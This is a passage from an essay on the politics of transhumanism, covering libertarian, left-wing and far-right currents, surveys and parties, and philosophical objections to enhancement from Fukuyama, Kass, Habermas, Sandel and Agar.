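Technoprogressives want enhancement developed under democratic control and made available to all. Hughes defends this position on strategic as well as moral grounds. Much opposition to new technology comes from people who fear that it will be unsafe or will serve only the rich. He argues that libertarians can offer these people only the promise that prices will fall, and so cannot build a movement large enough to protect the freedoms they care about. Safety regulation and public provision would address these fears directly.

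The World Transhumanist Association's first FAQ, from 1999, already allowed for this position without requiring it. The FAQ noted that poor people now enjoy technologies that only the rich once had. But it conceded that expensive intelligence enhancement could widen inequality, and suggested that a society that found this unacceptable should redistribute wealth instead of banning the technology. It listed "genetic enhancements covered by social security" as one example of a free service.

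Hughes developed the programme in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and in 2014 he and other technoprogressives issued the Technoprogressive Declaration at a conference in Paris. Its signatories hold that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy, and they call for well-regulated technologies that everyone can use. They also want alliances with other movements for freedom and social justice.

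Ronald Bailey, a science journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticised *Citizen Cyborg* and defended the market as the best way to guarantee a right to enhancement. Hughes's own account illustrates the libertarian worry that citizens who control a technology may ban it. While Hughes was calling for democratic control, President George W. Bush had put Leon Kass, a bioconservative, in charge of his bioethics council, and Kass had brought in Francis Fukuyama, who had just written a book against genetic engineering. Technoprogressives can answer that voters can also ban a market in enhancement, and that they are less likely to want a ban if they expect to share in the benefits.

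Hughes has since changed his mind about how these voters divide. In *Citizen Cyborg* he predicted that attitudes to technology would form a third political axis, roughly independent of the economic and cultural ones. FM-2030 had made a similar prediction in the 1970s, calling his politics neither left nor right but "upwing". Hughes (2020) concludes in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* that the culture war absorbed the new axis. In American polling he cites, 53 per cent of graduates, but only a third of people without a college education, said that technology had increased their opportunities to advance at work. In another poll, 38 per cent of those with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers in general, against 19 per cent of those without a degree.

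These polls concern automation and careers, so they are indirect evidence about enhancement. But Hughes also cites surveys that link education to support for gene therapies and brain-computer interfaces. A coalition of graduates might favour enhancement because its members expect to get it first, which from his point of view is the wrong reason.

### Socialists and anarchists

To the left of Hughes's social democracy are transhumanists who doubt that redistribution is enough. Hughes counts the nineteenth-century utopian socialists and H. G. Wells among their predecessors. Hughes argues that the left lost its enthusiasm for remaking humanity only after Nazi eugenics and the atomic bomb. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, a long-standing member of the extropian list, argued that if automation destroys most jobs, everyone should receive a guaranteed income as an inheritance, because generations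 of workers built the economy that made the robots possible and their descendants all own a share of it.

Automation also led Luis Arroyo, vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party, to socialism, as Arroyo tells Hughes in Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*. Raised partly among Jehovah's Witnesses, who promised eternal life, Arroyo left religion for the longevity movement. Arroyo also moved from the far right to Marx after finding that the right's only answer to mass unemployment was to keep human workers for the sake of tradition. Arroyo now belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America and wants technology to be publicly owned or at least democratically accountable.

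Arroyo's sharpest dispute with libertarians is over exit, the idea of escaping regulation by founding new communities offshore or in special zones. Hughes objects that longevity treatments should reach everyone, not only "people who fly to an offshore island with unregulated medicine". A libertarian could reply that such places let patients test treatments that their own governments forbid, and that the results may help people who stay at home, though that depends on someone collecting and publishing them.

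Arroyo and Hughes both see some sense in a vanguard of politically educated activists, but differ in emphasis on China. Arroyo thinks China at least attempts something like public control of data centres, though with "obvious authoritarian baggage". Hughes is nervous that some left transhumanists admire China, because nobody in China can hold its leadership to account.

Anarcho-transhumanists reject the state, and most also reject capitalism. The writer William Gillis argues that people should seek to expand their physical freedom just as they seek to expand their social freedom. Anarcho-transhumanists favour open access to technology, including 3D printing and do-it-yourself biology, but this would also give everyone access to lethal tools. Gillis's answer to this problem is a "social singularity", a moral transformation that would make coercion unnecessary. His position requires more optimism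 about human character than Hughes's or More's.

Some libertarian and some left-wing transhumanists believe in the Singularity, a sudden transformation of society by machines more intelligent than people. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, complains that this belief lets libertarians treat poverty and climate change as problems that will solve themselves. Yet in a survey of readers of his institute's website, 58 per cent of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, against 45 per cent of everybody else. He suggests that a sudden rupture appeals to revolutionaries too.

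### The far-right fringe

Sandberg and others saw early that talk of a superior humanity could attract fascists. In 1999 Lyle Burkhead, who took part in extropian circles, wrote that the Third Reich was the only existing model of a transhumanist state. Hughes reports that Burkhead apparently took the idea no further. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined the Transhuman webring, a chain of sites that linked to one another.

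The site's founder, who used the name Marcus Eugenicus, promoted "Prometheism", a plan to breed and engineer a new species with the help of state coercion. He said racial purity was not his goal but linked intelligence to race. Most members of the webring's email list abhorred his Nazism, but they disagreed about whether a Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether to expel the site. Defenders of free speech wanted every self-described transhumanist to be heard. The webring's owner avoided the choice by disbanding the ring. A successor barred racist sites, and Eugenicus started his own ring with some of the old members.

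The World Transhumanist Association responded more firmly in February 2002, when it adopted a resolution that doctrines of racial supremacy are incompatible with transhumanism's tolerance and humanist roots, and that organisations holding them are unwelcome as affiliates. In a second resolution, it named Eugenicus and his group as unacceptable. Max More had already rejected fascism, arguing that extropians value the individual above any collective.

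The association could control its membership, but not how others used its ideas. The aim of improving human beings by technology does not alone exclude a racist version, as Hughes concedes when he writes that people can combine that aim with any secular ideology. The rest of the Declaration excludes racism through its concern for all sentient beings and its insistence on personal choice.

### Surveys of the movement

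Surveys show a politically mixed movement, though all relied on volunteers. *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2004 and 2005, and that 45 per cent of them lived in the United States. Even if nobody answered twice, that is little more than a third of the membership claimed in 2005. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) notes that 90 per cent of respondents to the association's third survey, released in January 2008, were men. In the conversation with Arroyo, Hughes gives political shares for these surveys from memory, in round numbers.

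The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) published a survey of its small membership. The largest later poll, the Terasem survey, was open online for nine days in July 2012 (Pellissier, 2012, *Transhumanists*).

| Date | Respondents | Political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2002 | Extropian email list, cited by Hughes | 56% libertarian or anarchist; 15% other, mostly minimal-state |
| 2004 to 2008 | World Transhumanist Association members, as recalled in Technoprogressive Hub | about 40% left-wing; about 20% libertarian; 1–2% far right |
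| 2010 | Mormon Transhumanist Association, 120 members | on culture, 51% progressive and 7% conservative; on economics, 21% progressive and 35% conservative |
| July 2012 | 818 volunteers, reported by Pellissier | 32.7% liberal; 27.4% libertarian; 16.9% socialist; 15.6% moderate; 4.2% Marxist |

The Terasem survey recruited largely from the social media followers of a few well-known futurists, so its respondents' politics partly reflect whom those futurists attracted. Of those who answered, 90 per cent were male and 85 per cent white. One editor, Amara Angelica, declined to publicise the survey because of concerns about privacy and the survey's method. The term "liberal" is also ambiguous, since Americans use it for the moderate left and many Europeans use it for supporters of free markets. Counting liberals as left would put the left at 54 per cent.

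Libertarians were a majority only on the extropians' own list, which suggests their early prominence came from organisation and volume more than from numbers in the wider movement. These figures are old, and Hughes himself thinks billionaires' money has since changed the movement's politics.

### Parties and candidates

Transhumanists have had little success in elections. Vita-More won a Green Party council seat in Los Angeles in 1992 on a transhumanist platform, but left after a year because she found the party too preoccupied with the environment. The best-known candidate is Zoltan Istvan, a former journalist who wrote the novel *The Transhumanist Wager*. He founded the US Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for president under its name in 2016, touring the country in a coffin-shaped bus. No state listed him on its ballot, and he received 95 write-in votes, according to the encyclopedia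 article *Transhumanist Party*.

In December 2015 Istvan took a six-article Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol. Fuller reprints it. It includes a right to seek an indefinite lifespan for everyone, including sentient machines, as well as morphological freedom and a duty to guard against existential risks. Article 2 bars cultural and religious perspectives from influencing policy in ways that impede life-extension research, "under penalty of law". A libertarian should find that alarming, since voters and legislators act on such perspectives all the time.

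Istvan's later career fits Sandberg's remark about transhumanism and its hosts. He ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018 and came fifteenth in the primary with 14,462 votes. In 2020 he sought the Republican presidential nomination and won 0.07 per cent of the primary vote. He entered the 2026 race for governor as a Democrat and withdrew in February, before the primary. He supported a basic income through several of these party changes, and as a Libertarian he proposed funding it by leasing out federal land instead of raising taxes.

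The party he founded now mostly endorses other people's candidates. Its 2020 presidential nominee, Charlie Kam, had no ballot access. In 2026 it backed five candidates, its largest slate in any election cycle, including a Green for Wisconsin secretary of state and an independent for the Arizona legislature, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. It also works with the Pirate Party in a coalition that backed an independent for the Pennsylvania House, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Drew Bingaman for Pennsylvania State House* (2026). Votes for such candidates are weak evidence of support for transhumanism. Arroyo, who describes the party's leadership as libertarian, blames its weakness partly on high barriers to ballot access and values the party as much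 for political education as for winning office.

### A drug that slows ageing

Suppose a company develops a pill that slows ageing in healthy people who take it from the age of fifty. Short trials show better health and few side effects, but it will take decades to learn how much longer users live, or whether a rare harm appears after twenty years. Libertarian and left-wing transhumanists would disagree about who should license the pill and who should pay for it.

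A strict libertarian would let the company sell the pill to informed adults at once, with private certifiers to assess it and courts to punish fraud. Arithmetic based on the proactionary principle supports this view. If the pill adds one healthy year to the average life but kills one user in a thousand twenty years early, the average loss is about a week, and the average gain is about fifty times larger. The pill would remain worthwhile on average until it killed about one user in twenty, so a regulator who withheld it for ten years over a small risk would do more harm than good.

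But the argument depends on the figure of one in a thousand, which only long trials can establish. A company that is already free to sell the pill has little reason to pay for a trial that might ruin it. Technoprogressives would therefore keep a public regulator. It could license the pill early if the company agreed to track users and publish the results. More's principle calls for proportionate measures, so it seems to permit this. Anarchists would abolish both the licence and the patent and let community laboratories make the pill. This would get the pill to people quickly and cheaply, but small groups of users would struggle to detect a rare harm that takes twenty years to appear.

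Libertarians would charge the user for the pill. Rich early buyers would cover the cost of development, and the price would fall once the patent expired. That delay is tolerable for telephones, but a 75-year-old who cannot afford the pill may die before the patent expires. Technoprogressives would cover the pill through public insurance. Hughes thinks access to longevity therapies could unite progressives with working-class conservatives, who need convincing that such drugs will not be only for the rich, though no election has tested this. Socialists like Arroyo would probably go further and want the public to own the patent, so that taxpayers did not have to buy the pill at a monopoly price.

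Istvan's Bill of Rights matches the left's position on this point. Article 6 would classify involuntary ageing as a disease and have governments offer their citizens the means to overcome it. This would be expensive even if the treatment were cheap. Fuller observes that the founders of the welfare state did not foresee that people would live longer without being able to pay correspondingly more tax. If people lived ten years longer and still retired at 65, workers would have to support them for those extra years. Public provision would therefore probably require later retirement, which many of the workers Hughes hopes to win over would resent.

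## The secular defence of human nature

Libertarian and left-wing transhumanists disagree about who should sell and pay for an anti-ageing pill, but both want people to have it. Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature, are not sure people should have it. Some reason from religious belief, but their best-known arguments don't require it.

In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) names six prominent bioconservatives, including Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, and says that bioconservatives want global bans on many promising enhancements. Bostrom is a transhumanist describing his opponents, and his description fits some critics of enhancement badly. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects mainly to parents designing their children, and the American philosopher Michael Sandel objects more to an attitude than to any technology.

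### Equal rights and a human essence

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare if people embraced it (quoted in Bostrom's 2004 reply, *Transhumanism*). Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on President Bush's bioethics council, chose transhumanism.

Fukuyama (2004), in an essay also titled *Transhumanism*, starts from the claim in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. In 1776 the signers did not count women or black people, and the most serious political fights in American history have been over who qualifies as fully human. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles someone to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this belief depends on the idea that all people share an essence that matters far more than their differences in skin colour,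 beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If some people become superior, he asks, what rights will they claim, and what rights will the people they leave behind still have?

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama called this essence "Factor X", meaning whatever remains of a person once all accidental characteristics are removed. He identified it with the whole formed by reason, language, moral choice and emotion, rather than with any one of them, and traced it to human genes.

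Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, the quality of being worthy or noble. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. Fukuyama seems to assume that moral recognition is in fixed supply, so that extending it to new beings would take it from infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. But Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white peoples without anyone else losing theirs.

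The historical evidence supports Bostrom less than it seems to. Every group on his list was human, and its advocates usually argued that its members were as human as anybody else, which is Fukuyama's point. In each case, too, the powerful extended recognition to people with less power. Fukuyama worries instead that beings with greater capacities will stop recognising ordinary people as equals, and the history of the franchise offers little evidence about that.

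The philosopher Allen Buchanan has a better answer in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argues that the moral status of persons depends on a threshold. Anyone with the capacities that make someone a person, such as the capacity to give and respond to reasons, has full status, and having more of those capacities doesn't increase it. Voting works similarly, since everyone who has reached eighteen gets one vote, however old they are. On this view equality doesn't depend on a human essence, and a posthuman who claimed superior rights would be making a moral mistake.

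Fukuyama also leaves it unclear why enhancement would affect the essence. If a genius and a person of modest ability have equal rights because they share this essence, then raising someone's intelligence should not threaten it. If the essence consists of capacities that technology can raise, people already have it in different degrees, and it is a poor basis for equality. He could fall back on the psychological claim that people will stop treating one another as equals once the differences become large enough. That might be true, and Buchanan's argument does not refute it, because people may not follow a sound principle.

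George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, three American lawyers and bioethicists, make a much more alarming version of this prediction. They expect posthumans to see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and think ordinary people might strike first. They would therefore treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as "crimes against humanity". Bostrom answers that laws and institutions already protect the weak from the strong. The tallest nine-tenths of the population, for example, could enslave the shortest tenth but do not. He also expects a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified, instead of two species.

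This argument is convincing for modest enhancements. It fails for beings so capable that a few of them could take over the planet, because no institution could restrain them. Bostrom concedes this and says that anyone who wants to create such a being must first ensure that it has humane inclinations. For such beings, he accepts the burden of proof that Fukuyama wants to place on transhumanists generally.

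Fukuyama also argues, without appealing to rights, that good human traits are tied to bad ones. Without aggression people could not defend themselves, without feelings of exclusivity they would not be loyal, and without jealousy they would never love. He concludes that modifying one trait would also modify the traits linked to it, with results that nobody can foresee. Buchanan replies that critics exaggerate how interdependent evolution has made the parts of organisms. He argues that organisms have modular parts, which can change without disrupting everything else, and that evolution could hardly work if they did not.

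General reasoning cannot settle how closely jealousy is linked to love. Fukuyama offers no evidence for the link, and the existence of modules somewhere in the body does not show that jealousy is one. Fukuyama's argument is a good reason to be slow and careful with changes to emotion, but it has little bearing on resistance to infection. He also doesn't explain why the connections between traits would make enhancement too dangerous but leave psychiatric drugs acceptable.

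### Repugnance

Kass, a physician and biochemist who chaired Bush's council, is the critic most closely associated with disgust. He wrote his famous essay on the subject in 1997, after the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, to argue for a ban on human cloning. In the expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he holds that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. He argues that hardly anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, yet nobody considers the horror suspect for that reason. Kass infers that those who dismiss a widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition must bear the burden of proof.

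The difficulty is how to recognise a crucial case. Many people once felt a similar revulsion at marriage between black and white people, and would have said that their revulsion protected something profound. Kass needs a reason to trust his own feeling and not theirs, but that reason would then justify his judgement in place of repugnance.

Kass's record on new reproductive technology is not encouraging either. In 1972 he argued that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. Bostrom recalls that others in the 1970s forecast severe psychological damage in children who learned they came from a test tube, and says this proved entirely false. Kass could answer that people's getting used to in vitro fertilisation doesn't show it is harmless, since he thinks the loss of some repugnances was a change for the worse. But then it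 is hard to see what could count against a revulsion, since neither its persistence nor its disappearance would.

The objections show that repugnance cannot settle whether something is wrong, but it can still be a reason to examine the question more closely. Most people remain certain that incest is wrong even after every argument they can think of fails, and it would be odd to give up that certainty for that reason. People are much less certain that enhancement is wrong, because many feel no horror at a better memory or a longer life.

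In the essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) asks whether there is wisdom in people's repugnance at drugs that erase memories or at seventy-year-olds bearing children. He admits that it will be hard to say what is wrong with giving any one person a more youthful body or a happier mind, and then looks for arguments against it.

### Achievement and effort

Kass first sets aside the usual objections to enhancement. He grants that safety matters, but argues that free people may accept risks and that safety raises the same issue whether a drug treats disease or improves on health. He also grants that unequal access matters, but finds it odd to complain that the poor will miss out on something dehumanising, which he compares to complaining that the food is contaminated and the portions are small. He does not fault a technique for being artificial, since human beings have improved their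 lot by artifice "beginning with the needle and the fig leaf".

Kass is troubled by how the improvement comes about. People who improve by practice or study can understand how their actions lead to the result. Someone who repeatedly confronts frightening things can see how this might make them braver. Someone who takes a drug that removes fear feels the effect without understanding it in human terms, and has not acquired courage. Similarly, a good mood makes sense as a response to the arrival of a loved one, while a mood that comes from a pill has no such connection to the person's life. For example, it would matter to Kass if a woman said she loved him only because she had taken "erotogenin", an imaginary drug that mimics falling in love.

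The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003) develops the same argument, often in the same words. If computer chips in someone's brain could download a physics textbook, the Council asks, would that person know physics? It suspects that achievements reached by impersonal means are not fully a person's own. But it allows many exceptions. A drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand or keeps a pianist's palms dry is not the source of the skill. A stimulant may help a student learn, but the student still does the learning. The Council would not call it cheating if biotechnology helped people born at a disadvantage. It says it condemns neither biotechnology nor the pursuit of excellence.

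Those exceptions cover much of what transhumanists want. Someone with a better memory still has to study to learn Greek, and immunity to disease and a longer healthy life are not achievements. Kass's test also rules out too much, because people rarely understand in human terms how ordinary influences work on them. Sleep, for example, improves concentration through processes that the sleeper knows nothing about. Kass says that coffee and alcohol differ from pills because people take them in social settings that give them meaning, but pills could acquire such settings too.

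The British philosopher John Harris draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with education. In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), he argues that if it is good to make children more intelligent by schooling, it is good to do so by equally safe biological means, and that people may even have a duty to do so. This works for goods whose value lies in the result, such as knowing how to treat a patient, but not where the process is part of the good. Someone who takes a helicopter to the summit has the view but hasn't climbed the mountain, and a drug that produced love without any knowledge of the other person would leave out most of what people want from love. Harris needs to show, case by case, that an enhancement preserves the process whenever the process matters.

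Kass's larger fear is that people will give up striving altogether. In a 2002 book that Bostrom quotes, Kass cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* and predicted that the technical conquest of human nature would end in mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, and that "Promethean man will become a contented cow". Bostrom answers that the novel's characters are not posthuman, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of enhancement. He argues that the best protection against such rulers is to defend people's freedom to choose for themselves.

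Bostrom is right about the novel, but freedom of choice does not answer all of Kass's objections. In the 2003 essay, Kass describes how a society could come to resemble the novel's without world controllers. People freely choose whatever satisfies the most common desires, and although each choice may be unobjectionable, together they make society more uniform, with a higher floor and a lower ceiling. Defending morphological freedom does not prevent this, because the uniformity results from free choices. Whether it would happen is an open question. Kass raises it as a worry and gives no evidence that people given the means to change themselves would become more alike.

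### Author of one's own life

Jürgen Habermas belonged to the Frankfurt School, a tradition of left-wing social criticism. He spent nearly three-quarters of a century in public debate and died in March 2026 at the age of 96 (Pensky, 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*). A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Will we be the authors of our lives?*) heard echoes of Fukuyama in Habermas's book on genetics, but noted that its framework was Habermas's own theory of communicative action, in which morality depends on people giving one another reasons and treating one another as equals.

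Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, is concerned with what he calls liberal eugenics, the practice of leaving the genetic design of embryos to their parents' choice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can take part in morality as equals only if each regards herself as the author of her own life, and if no relationship places one person permanently under another's design.
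2. Children can answer back to their upbringing. Parents influence them largely through reasons and expectations, and a child who grows up can reconsider these and reject them.
3. Nobody can answer back to a gene. If parents choose a child's genes to suit their own preferences, the child meets an intention that she can interpret but cannot dispute or undo.
4. The parents therefore become co-authors of her life, and she can never exchange roles with them, because the product cannot design its designer.
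5. Once she knows this, she may no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of the people who made her.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme evils that everybody would want to avoid, because parents can reasonably assume that the future child would consent. The harm he has in mind is a "self-devaluation" by designed people; he does not claim that they would lack rights or that others would look down on them. His argument does not apply to adults who alter themselves, so it does not challenge the core of Sandberg's morphological freedom.

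The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy objected that a person's moral standing should not depend on whether her genes came from chance or from somebody's decision. Bostrom makes the same point, arguing that she has as much choice over her life either way, and probably more if her parents gave her better health, more talents or more self-control. He adds that if people learned that playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a violinist might find out that her parents had "programmed" her.

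In a postscript written in January 2002, Habermas answers several such objections. He argues that choice differs from chance because somebody is responsible for a choice. A young woman who wants to be a musician can ask her parents why they chose mathematical rather than musical talent for her. He accepts that drilling a small child into a tennis champion may have equally irreversible effects, and concludes that it deserves the same criticism. He also doubts that parents can know which capacities will widen a child's options. An excellent memory can be a curse if it leaves someone unable to forget, and high intelligence might produce ceaseless ambition in a competitive society.

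The point about responsibility is strong, but it doesn't favour leaving embryos alone. Habermas himself says that once parents have this power, every person can regard her genome as the result of somebody's act or omission, whether or not anyone altered it. A girl with a poor memory could then ask why her parents did nothing. A general ban would spare her parents that question, but she could still put it to the legislators. If being the product of a decision open to criticism damages a person's sense of being the author of her own life, the damage occurs once the technology exists, even if nobody uses it.

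Habermas is also too confident that parents pass on their intentions along with their genes. A Metapsychology reviewer of *The Future of Human Nature* thought his argument could be accused of misunderstanding how the genome shapes organisms. Genes that raise the chance of musical ability do not make anyone practise. The more general the capacity, the harder it is to see how the child is living out someone else's plan. His argument is stronger for narrow choices, such as selecting for perfect pitch because the parents want a violinist, though even then the child can give up the violin.

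Bostrom also claims that later generations could reverse changes they dislike. This claim is weaker because it assumes that they would have the means. Someone who resents a change that shaped her brain before birth may have no way to undo it, and no present technology provides one. The remaining dispute is mostly empirical. Habermas says only that designed people "may" come to feel this way, and Bostrom treats that as one risk to weigh against the risks of an unmodified genome. Experience with in vitro fertilisation favours Bostrom, but the comparison is imperfect because those parents chose to have a child and did not choose what it would be like.

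Habermas had long held that in a society with many world-views, philosophers should judge what is just and leave people to decide what makes a life good. According to *Ruptured formalism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, bioethics forced him to abandon that restraint. He partly accepted this when he argued that morality must be embedded in an "ethics of the species", a shared understanding of what human beings are. People who do not share that understanding could reasonably ask why it should limit what they do.

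### Life as a gift

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, begins by rejecting most of the arguments above. Parents who design a child do not take away her freedom to choose her own traits, because nobody has that freedom, and the autonomy argument cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. Sandel also rejects the objection that enhancement is unfair, since some athletes have always had better genes than others, and governments could subsidise enhancements for the poor. He does not think the problem is lack of effort either, because no one thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. People admire natural gifts as well as striving, and would be dismayed to learn that a graceful, effortless player had relied on drugs.

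Enhancement troubles Sandel because it expresses a drive to mastery. He argues that people who want to remake nature to suit their purposes fail to appreciate that their talents and powers are not wholly their own doing, and that not everything is open to any use they like. Parenthood, he thinks, teaches this best, because parents love children they did not choose. He calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. Parents who design their children lose some of that openness, even if the children are perfectly free. His objection extends beyond biology to parents who manage their children's schooling and sport with the same anxious ambition.

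Sandel defends the idea that talents are gifts in secular terms, though he calls this attitude partly religious and talk of gifts may seem to require a giver. He argues that without a sense of giftedness, people would lose humility. They would also face an explosion of responsibility: a coach who today blames a player for standing in the wrong place might tomorrow blame him for being too short. Finally, they would lose solidarity. In his view, successful people owe something to the unsuccessful largely because talent is a matter of luck, and if talent became an achievement, the rich would think they deserved everything they had.

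Kass shares Sandel's dislike of the drive to mastery, but he gave one of the best replies to the argument Sandel had set out in a working paper for the Council. Kass objected that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and that gratitude is no guide to which gifts to accept and which to fight. He thought the argument needed a further claim, that something in human nature is good in itself, and he tried to supply it. Bostrom goes further and says that any human mother who treated her children as nature does would be in prison.

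Sandel answers that healing the sick honours nature because it allows natural capacities to flourish. This requires a firm line between healing and enhancement, and his own examples show how hard it is to draw. When he wrote, American regulators had just approved growth hormone for healthy boys whom doctors expected to be shorter than five feet three inches as adults. Two boys of the same height may face the same teasing and practical difficulties, one because his body makes too little hormone and the other because his parents are short. Sandel would have to say that treating the first honours nature while treating the second expresses a wish to master it. Kass thought the distinction between therapy and enhancement too weak to settle moral questions.

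Buchanan objects that wanting to improve something is different from wanting to master everything. Parents who would protect a child's memory from decline may still accept the child's character, looks and choice of career. This seems right about many people, and it limits Sandel's claim to the motives of some people who seek enhancement.

The solidarity argument has a different weakness. Sandel points out, against the defenders of autonomy, that nobody chooses their own genes. That would still be true of people whose parents selected their genes. They would be lucky to have parents with money and foresight, and would owe as much to the less lucky as talented people do now. Adults who bought their own talents might have a better claim to deserve the results, but they too would mostly be people who could afford them. Sandel may still be right that the rich would feel more entitled, but many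 rich people already feel entitled without genetic engineering, and the remedy is probably to argue against that attitude.

The surviving claim is about character, that it is bad for parents to treat a child as a project. Many transhumanists could agree with it. It doesn't settle whether to accept a particular enhancement, and it is a weak basis for a government ban.

### The politics of the critics

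Kass worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and blamed the sexual revolution, feminism and the gay rights movement for weakening resistance to cloning. Habermas came from the Frankfurt School, and his last newspaper essay, in November 2025, defended a united Europe. Sandel ends by arguing for sharing wealth with the least advantaged. The idea of a bias in favour of existing things, which Pugh and colleagues examined, came from Cohen, a socialist.

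Harry (2007), in *The Case Against Perfection*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber about Sandel's book, describes moving between these positions. Harry's instincts about choosing children's traits had been conservative, but Harry's assumptions were libertarian, so without a good reason to forbid the technologies, Harry favoured allowing them. Harry later came to accept Cohen's kind of conservatism and was ready to agree with Sandel.

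The critics also see different threats to freedom. After presenting his argument in the United States, Habermas wrote that Americans in the tradition of John Locke want to protect individuals from the state, so they see a parent's choice of genes as one more private right. He was at least as worried about the power private persons have over one another, and thought the state had a duty to protect the weaker side. Socialists have long made the same complaint about the power of employers. Kass's fear of a comfortable, uniform society comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, and is more about the decline of excellence than the abuse of power.

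Their practical conclusions are just as varied. Kass wanted to outlaw human cloning. Habermas would restrict genetic intervention in embryos to therapeutic goals. The Council's report contained no recommendations, and Sandel's essay doesn't propose a law.

### Moderate enhancement

Sandel quotes Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, as a defender of liberal eugenics who would let parents improve their children's capacities provided they did not steer the children towards one plan of life. Agar still accepts a good deal of enhancement, but he later argued against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He defines radical enhancement as raising capacities far beyond what human beings can now reach, while moderate enhancement keeps them within or close to that range.

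Agar argues that much of what people value is valuable from a human point of view, though he does not claim that human nature is sacred or that the present human range is the best possible. In chess, for example, computers have played better than any person for decades, yet people still follow the human champions because they can imagine facing the same problems with similar minds. Agar thinks that a radically enhanced person would lose this sort of connection to ordinary human activities and relationships, including many that had made their life worth living. In his view, more capacity makes a person more effective, but beyond some point it stops making their life better.

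Agar's argument challenges the premise that the transhumanist case needs most, that raising capacities past the human range would keep making lives better. Bostrom's evidence was that gifted people want more of their gifts. But gifted musicians still play for human audiences and compare themselves with human musicians, so their wish for more talent is not evidence that they would be better off with abilities that separated them from other humans. Agar can also accept everything the reversal tests support, since those tests work best for small changes.

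Transhumanists can reply that someone might become posthuman in small steps, none of which would cut them off from what they cared about the day before. Growing up is similar, since a five-year-old would be appalled at an adult's indifference to toys, but adults don't much regret it. Agar can answer that children grow into a life that other people already share and can vouch for, while nobody can vouch for a posthuman one. That is probably a good reason to hesitate, though a weaker one if many people make the change together and keep one another company. Agar also has trouble saying where moderate enhancement ends. A vague boundary can still be real, like the one between a short and a long life, but it is hard to write into law.

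Agar also disputes Buchanan's threshold of moral status. In a 2013 paper he argued that it may be possible to create "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than that of persons, as that of persons is higher than that of mice. Ordinary people can hardly describe what would confer such a status, though mice cannot describe what confers ours either. If post-persons existed, it might sometimes be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake, so Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create them. This revives Fukuyama's question about the rights of those left behind, without relying on Factor X. Buchanan can fairly ask what the higher status would consist in, and nobody has given a convincing answer. But Bostrom makes the same kind of argument when he compares human beings with chimpanzees, and a transhumanist who uses it to show that there are values beyond human imagination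 will find it awkward to rule out a moral status beyond human imagination.

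## Religious objections and religious transhumanists

Sandel described human talents as gifts and tried to avoid naming a giver, but religious critics of transhumanism say the giver is God. Most accept that people are right to want to become more than they are, but argue that only God can make this happen. Some other believers have joined the transhumanists because they think God works partly through technology.

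### The Catholic documents of 2026

The longest Catholic response to transhumanism is *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. The commission approved it unanimously in 2025, and the head of the doctrinal office authorised its publication in February 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's approval.

The Commission distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. It defines transhumanism much as the movement does, but adds that transhumanists keep human beings at the centre of the world and trust progress uncritically. It says posthumanists doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and treat the boundary between people and machines as fluid. The Commission calls the transhumanist quest for immortality within this world a presumption "that is both naive and arrogant", and describes posthumanism as an escape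 that begins by devaluing humanity.

Transhumanists would object to parts of this. The Transhumanist Declaration describes overcoming ageing as a possibility but does not mention immortality, and its support for the welfare of animals and artificial minds weakens the charge that transhumanists care only about human beings. The Commission also combines two groups under the name "posthumanists". Critical posthumanists question the special place of humanity, but the evolutionary leap that the Commission attributes to posthumanists is mostly a transhumanist hope.

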